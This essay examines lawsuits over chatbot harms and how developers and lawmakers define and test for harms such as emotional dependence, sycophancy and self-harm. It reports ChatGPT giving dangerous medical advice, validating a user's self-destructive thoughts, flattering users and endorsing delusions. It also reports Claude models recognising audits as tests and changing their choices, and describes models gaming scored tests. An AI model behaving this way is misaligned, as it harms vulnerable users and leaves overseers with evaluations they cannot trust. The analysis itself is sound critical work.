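Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, says relying on ChatGPT nearly killed him. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), he had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. He began using GPT-4o in June 2024. When he asked it about a numb thigh that October, it told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a doctor.

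The complaint alleges that these disclaimers became rarer as his conversations grew longer. ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and wrote him a recovery plan. It later encouraged him to stay in a recliner and told him the tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". On 13 July 2025 blood clots in both lungs almost killed him, and his doctors said his immobility had probably caused them.

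Winters blames GPT-4o's sycophancy and authoritative tone for a "dangerous reliance" that isolated him from relatives who wanted him to get medical care. But his injury is the blood clots, so jurors would only have to believe that he trusted ChatGPT enough to stay in the chair, and people can trust bad advice without having a disorder. OpenAI could reply that Winters might have stayed at home anyway, because doctors had disappointed him for three years.

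The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a similar claim about mental health treatment in another lawsuit. The epilepsy claim is simpler because a doctor can tell a jury whether a medication schedule was dangerous without taking a position on chatbot dependence.

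### Sycophancy, memory and human-like manner as defects

The petition lists five features that OpenAI allegedly designed to foster dependency: a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that convey human-like empathy, heightened sycophancy, persistent attempts to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Focusing on features helps plaintiffs because they can investigate them without examining anyone's mind. ChatGPT has a memory, for example, and a tester can compare its replies to the same message with the memory on and off.

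A design can be defective even if the product works as its maker intended. The Raines allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated their son's self-destructive thoughts. Plaintiffs often point to a safer alternative to show that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. In the DelusionEval tests, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which suggests that OpenAI had a safer model in this respect before it released GPT-4o. But the way the test excerpts were chosen may bias the comparison against GPT-4o.

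Winters can compare GPT-4o's later responses with its earlier ones. If his complaint is accurate, its responses in October 2024 included advice to consult a doctor, so the model was capable of producing that advice the following summer.

The plaintiffs can't rely only on the sycophantic update of April 2025, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. Those who came to harm later were using other versions of GPT-4o, so they have to show that those versions were defective too.

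Lists of features also contain disputed terms. Individual researchers often disagree about which replies are sycophantic, and "human-like empathy" could describe almost any polite reply to someone who is upset. Even if jurors agreed that a feature was defective, they would still have to decide what it had done to the plaintiff, so the dispute would again be about the user's mental state.

It is also uncertain whether a chatbot is legally a product. Strict liability, which does not require a plaintiff to prove carelessness, applies to products, but courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If they treat chatbots the same way, plaintiffs can still claim negligence, as K.G.M. did against Meta and YouTube. Those claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

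State attorneys general use the same features to support a different claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming without basis that its products are safe. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. They could prove that intention without showing that chatbot dependence is a disorder, because a company can try to make people dependent and fail. They would need other evidence that the products were unsafe, and most of their examples involve physical danger, such as encouraging violence or giving bad medical advice.

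### The companies' defences

OpenAI answered the Raines in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that for several years before he used it, he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had also directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

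Adam's history is probably OpenAI's best evidence on causation, since it suggests that he might have died even without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could still have been a substantial factor, and a vulnerable person may be easier to harm. Because Adam disclosed the history to ChatGPT, his parents can argue that he had told the product how vulnerable he was. The 100 referrals help OpenAI by showing that a safeguard was working, but they also help his parents by showing that ChatGPT kept talking to him after repeatedly detecting danger.

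OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reported. It pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm or to treat ChatGPT as their only source of facts. This defence seems weaker, because a company that bans a use has evidently foreseen it, and OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of planning suicide.

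None of these arguments depends on whether a disorder is real. OpenAI would have more reason to raise that question against Brooks, whose alleged injury is a contested condition.

In other cases OpenAI has argued that it could not have foreseen what a user would do. A woman is suing the company in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her lawsuit, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This dispute is about what OpenAI could have learned from his conversations, not whether he was ill.

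In Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. Social media companies could blame other people's posts, but a chatbot company's own product generates the replies. The company can still argue that sycophancy consists of words, so a complaint about it is a complaint about speech.

### Rulings and settlements

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She let Garcia's claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed, but whether the chatbot was a product remained open, according to Mondaq. The case settled before the court considered the merits of those claims, so the court never decided whether Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

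On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. OpenAI had supported coordination. Murphy paused the cases until another judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. His order did not address whether "AI-related delusional disorder" exists or whether ChatGPT can cause it.

Two rulings in April 2026 were also preliminary. The estate of Suzanne Adams's son had sued OpenAI in federal court, and OpenAI argued that the suit was too similar to her case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue because the state proceedings might not resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

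In the other case, a woman said that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order is meant to prevent future harm, and it was not a finding that ChatGPT had caused the man's delusions.

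No chatbot case is known to have reached a jury verdict or a ruling on expert evidence by early December 2026. In July the San Francisco judge was only beginning to plan litigation that could last for years.

The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question about 15 experts in the first eight cases. California's test for expert evidence may favour the plaintiffs, because under *Garner* an expert does not need a published study with the same conclusion. That precedent helps the man with bipolar disorder more than Brooks, whose illness OpenAI could dispute. The lawsuits over Adams and her son could show how much the test matters. Both concern the same conversations and deaths, but experts in her case will have to meet California's standard, while experts in his will have to meet the federal one.

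## Which harms developers test for and laws define

While the lawsuits over ChatGPT are pending trial, chatbot companies decide for themselves which harms to test for. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. In their safety frameworks, they specify which results call for extra precautions.

### What the companies test

OpenAI had long tested how its models respond to self-harm. In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, it said it was working on emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy. That October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

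The emotional reliance test checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Another language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that comply. The mental health test covers delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI published the test's first scores, which were 0.273 for the August version of GPT-5 and 0.926 for the October version.

OpenAI has since made these tests harder by using a language model to simulate a difficult user who responds to the tested model's replies. This can expose problems that appear only after many messages.

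Anthropic divides the subject differently. The mental health chapter of one of its recent cards has one part on suicide and self-harm and another on disordered eating, while a separate post on users' wellbeing covers sycophancy. In automated audits, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than the older Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. They did much worse in a test that began from real conversations, where Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic attributed this to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

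Google has been less specific. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave broad scores for content safety and tone, but no separate score for any of the harms discussed here.

The table's OpenAI percentages come from the company's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that ChatGPT began using in August. That model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, did better on all three tests with simulated users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

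| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | No heading in the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 | No heading among the mental health tests | No separate score |
| Emotional dependence | Simulated users; 96.1% of replies complied | No heading among the mental health tests | No separate score |
| Sycophancy | Scored in the 2025 card for GPT-5; no heading in the card for GPT-5.6 | Automated audits; Claude 4.5 models 70–85% below Opus 4.1 | Described as reduced, without a figure |
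| Delusion | Simulated users, within "mental health"; 98.1% complied | The same audits, with the same range | No separate score |
| Self-harm | Simulated users; 90.1% complied | Dedicated tests; Opus 5.5's mental health results comparable to Opus 5's | Part of a broad content-safety score |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | Possibly, but no stated minimum score | Possibly, but no threshold in its scaling policy | Its framework covers manipulation, but none of these harms by name |

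A missing heading does not prove that a company never runs a test. OpenAI promised to measure sycophancy after withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, and it may still do so under another name. But a customer or a regulator can't hold a company to a result it doesn't publish.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

Some test results have formal consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three capabilities that the company tracks against set thresholds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to a passage from the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes thresholds for automating AI research and for developing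 new biological and chemical weapons. Neither company has a threshold for emotional dependence or self-harm.

Google's framework comes a little closer because in September 2025 it added a level for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That level probably wouldn't cover a lonely user who becomes attached to a chatbot that nobody is misusing.

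OpenAI released a model in August even though it did worse than the previous model on a user-harm test. The share of compliant replies about self-harm fell from 96.7 per cent to 90.1 per cent, a drop OpenAI called statistically significant. It went ahead because experiments with real users had not shown an increase in bad replies. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the test and the experiments gave different results.

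Anthropic reported a similar problem with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse in some ways. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. A business that builds a different product on the same model does not automatically get those instructions.

Both decisions may have been sensible. A fix outside the model can protect users as well as retraining can, and a test with deliberately difficult simulated users may exaggerate a problem. But the company made the exception after seeing the result, and neither card states what result would have stopped the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The company also introduced alignment tests that can block even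 internal use of Astra models. A minimum score for self-harm or emotional reliance would therefore fit into its existing process.

### Why some harms get tests

Developers test for some harms that are less well defined than self-harm or delusions. Doctors recognise self-harm, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tests devoted to it. Neither diagnostic manual lists compulsive chatbot use, and neither company's cards have a heading for it. Emotional dependence is no more settled than compulsive use, and researchers define it in several incompatible ways, yet OpenAI tests for it before every major release. Sycophancy is also disputed, and both companies have published scores for it.

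OpenAI avoided the dispute over emotional dependence by testing ChatGPT's replies instead of its users. A grader can tell from a transcript whether ChatGPT presents itself as a substitute for the user's friends. Compulsive use is harder to detect this way, because a conversation can keep someone up until four in the morning even if each reply is harmless.

The need to follow users over time is therefore a good explanation for the missing test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes how the company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted how many of the new replies broke its rules. OpenAI forecast that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. This method can estimate how often a model will break the rules when talking to existing ChatGPT users, but it can't show whether the new model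 would lead them to come back more often or sleep less.

But OpenAI could get that information, so a lack of data can't fully explain the lack of a test. It holds the usage records, its 2025 study included a classifier for problematic use, and it checked the August model in experiments with real users. It could use the same experiments to compare how many people in each group chat through the night or report failed attempts to cut down.

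Severity explains part of the pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations in this field focused on emergencies because of their importance to safety. A bad reply to a suicidal user can contribute to a death within hours, so testing for that first makes sense. But severity doesn't explain why OpenAI later tested for emotional reliance and not compulsive use, since neither is usually an emergency.

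Lawsuits may have influenced when OpenAI added its new tests, which came two months after the Raines sued. But OpenAI was already testing for self-harm, and Anthropic tests for sycophancy and delusions although it is not a defendant in the best-known chatbot injury cases. Plaintiffs have also accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to prolong conversations, so if lawsuits alone determined what OpenAI tests for, it would test for compulsive use. Lawsuits could even discourage such a test, because states have used Meta's own research against the company.

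Lost business from acting on test results is a more plausible explanation for gaps in developers' testing than the cost of running the tests. Transluce, an outside research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers, and any of the large companies could afford that. A developer can reduce emotional reliance as OpenAI measures it by changing some of what the model says, whereas reducing compulsive use might mean that people use the product less. No published evidence shows that this concern stopped anyone from developing a test. Companies also sometimes test against their commercial interest, as when they test for sycophancy even though users tend to like sycophantic replies.

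Several explanations will fit a sample of only three companies and five harms. Developers probably created tests for the most severe harms first. The harms that still have no test seem to lack one more because a single conversation can't reveal the fault than because of the state of the science.

### Tests of accepted constructs have faults too

If AI developers used only valid measures, they would have to drop many of their current tests. A company might still cite the lack of a valid measure as its reason for not testing for addiction. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring faults in how researchers defined what they were testing, chose the tasks and scored the answers. For many benchmarks, researchers claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety,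 without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

Measurement faults are easy to find even in tests of uncontroversial subjects. A school mathematics benchmark made up of word problems also measures reading, and a model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers. Messick would have called both construct-irrelevant variance. Developers still publish such scores, and customers use them to choose between models. Imperfect measurement has not stopped companies from testing mathematics, so it can't be the whole reason they don't test for compulsive use.

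OpenAI checks the results of its user-harm tests for statistical significance, so it avoids the fault that Bean and colleagues found most often. But its August results suggest that the emotional reliance test is too small to reliably detect a tripling of the failure rate. Non-compliant replies more than tripled, from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent, and OpenAI treated the models as comparable because the change was not significant. If replies were independent, about 240 from each model would be enough to make a change of that size significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Replies within one conversation are not independent, so the test may include more than 240 per model and still be too small.

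The score can also make failures look rarer than a user would find them, because it counts replies and not conversations. Suppose a conversation has 20 replies and each has the same independent chance *p* of complying. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - p^{20}$$

If failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 20 responses would be about 20 per cent at the previous model's score of 98.9 per cent, and about 55 per cent at GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.1 per cent. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also chose difficult cases that do not represent ordinary use. Publishing the share of conversations with at least one failure would make the effect on users clearer.

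Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 per cent. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These audits were broader than the tests discussed here, but a model could well recognise a simulated user in crisis too. If it were kinder to people it suspected were fictional, its score would be a poor measure of how it treats real ones.

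Outside tests are a partial check. Transluce, advised by more than 30 clinical experts, scored models' responses to 157 simulated users, many of them suicidal, psychotic or manic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide.

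Transluce scored 14 behaviours and said that half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the other half are exploratory. This handles uncertainty well, because readers can give the exploratory results less weight and still have the information. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots to make the simulations more realistic. It also published the conversations, the scoring rules and a template of its agreements with the companies.

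Disputes can also persist when everyone agrees that a harm is real, because an outsider may apply a stricter standard than the developer. In its September card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved in all six of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. A month later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and said it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both statements could be true, because a product can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of a child-safety group's standard.

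### How lawmakers define the harm

Legislators can avoid the question of whether an addiction exists by regulating something easier to observe. California's SB 976, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, bars companies from providing "addictive feeds" to children without a parent's consent. Under the law, a feed is addictive if it selects or ranks media that users have posted or shared, based on information about the viewer or their device, whether or not the viewer experiences craving or loss of control. Exceptions include search results and posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow.

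A regulator can apply this definition by examining the software, but it is a crude measure of addictiveness. It covers a personalised feed that a teenager checks for five minutes a day, and it can exclude an endless stream of posts from accounts she follows, even if she can't stop scrolling. It also seems to leave out chatbots, because a chatbot's replies are not media that other users have shared.

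The legal challenge to SB 976 has been mostly about free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the rule on feeds in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. It held that whether a feed is protected expression depends on how each platform works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. The court blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from children by default. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own challenges that November. Until the end of 2026 the rule on feeds applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a child. From 1 January 2027 companies must reasonably determine users' ages.

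SB 243, also from California, deals with chatbots directly and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. That could include a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, although the law exempts systems used only for purposes like customer service. An operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a child must by default remind the child at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

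The law treats settled and contested harms much as the developers do. It requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report every year how many crisis referrals they made. For compulsive use, it requires only the reminder, which everyone under 18 gets whether or not they have a problem. An earlier draft would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique associated with gambling machines, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

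Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision. A separate ban covers exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Neither ban requires the victim to have a diagnosis.

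The ban would still be difficult to apply to a sycophantic chatbot. A regulator would have to show that flattery which emerged from training on users' ratings was a purposefully manipulative technique, that it led the user to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm was likely. The second is a question of specific causation, as in the American lawsuits. Under the Act, the dispute has moved from what the user's condition is called to how the chatbot influenced her.

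OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their other duties under the Act. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks developers must assess, but describes it mainly as influence over large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Emotional dependence could count only if a company or the European Commission decided it was a risk on a comparable scale. The duties the code covers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

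### Acting on provisional measures

These rules and tests all rely on measures that researchers have not fully validated. The case for waiting until they have is that a bad measure can itself do harm. If a questionnaire counts enthusiasm as addiction, a company that follows it will restrict people who are doing well. Statutory definitions are also hard to revise, so California may still be using its 2024 definition of an addictive feed long after researchers have found a better one.

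Waiting for a validated measure can also harm users, as it did when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy. If nobody uses provisional measures, a validated one may never be developed, because researchers improve a measure by finding out where it fails.

How good a measure needs to be depends on how it will be used. A reminder to take a break interrupts a contented user for only a few seconds, so it needs little evidence. A company can delay a release for two weeks because of a doubtful score, since it loses only some time. Closing a user's account, or telling a jury that a particular person is addicted, requires much stronger evidence.

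The stronger objection to provisional measures is that developers will optimise them. Once a company makes a score its target, the score can improve without any change in what it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This is a particular risk for emotional reliance, because OpenAI trains and grades its models against the same policy. OpenAI says its tests with simulated users have "enabled continued improvements in safety performance", which suggests that its developers work to raise these scores. A model might learn to end every affectionate conversation with a sentence about the value of friends. This would raise its score, but the user might ignore the sentence and keep talking for another three hours.

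SB 243's count of crisis referrals has the same weakness. A high count could mean that many users are in danger, that the chatbot is good at noticing when they are, or that it gives a hotline number to anyone who mentions feeling sad. An operator worried about its reputation could lower the count by making fewer referrals, which is the opposite of what the law intends.

Developers already know some ways to reduce this risk. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could resist attempts to get around its safety rules, it took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in training. It also built several of its alignment tests only after training had finished. OpenAI could test for emotional reliance in the same way, using simulated users and graders that the training team never sees. Transluce's openness makes this harder, because developers can train on published conversations as easily as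 critics can check them. An outside tester could publish its method and keep some of its simulated users secret.

A company can also change its tests before models learn to pass them. OpenAI has replaced older tests after its models came close to the maximum score, but it warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Running both the old and new tests for one release would solve most of that problem with little extra work.

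None of these precautions would show that a better score means fewer people come to harm. To show that, a developer would have to run a randomised trial of two model versions and compare their scores with users' later sleep, work and time with friends. If users of the version with the better emotional reliance score did no better on any of these, the developer would know to change the test. Legislators could require this kind of check from the largest companies without first defining addiction or dependence, and could set a date for revising their own definitions using the results.
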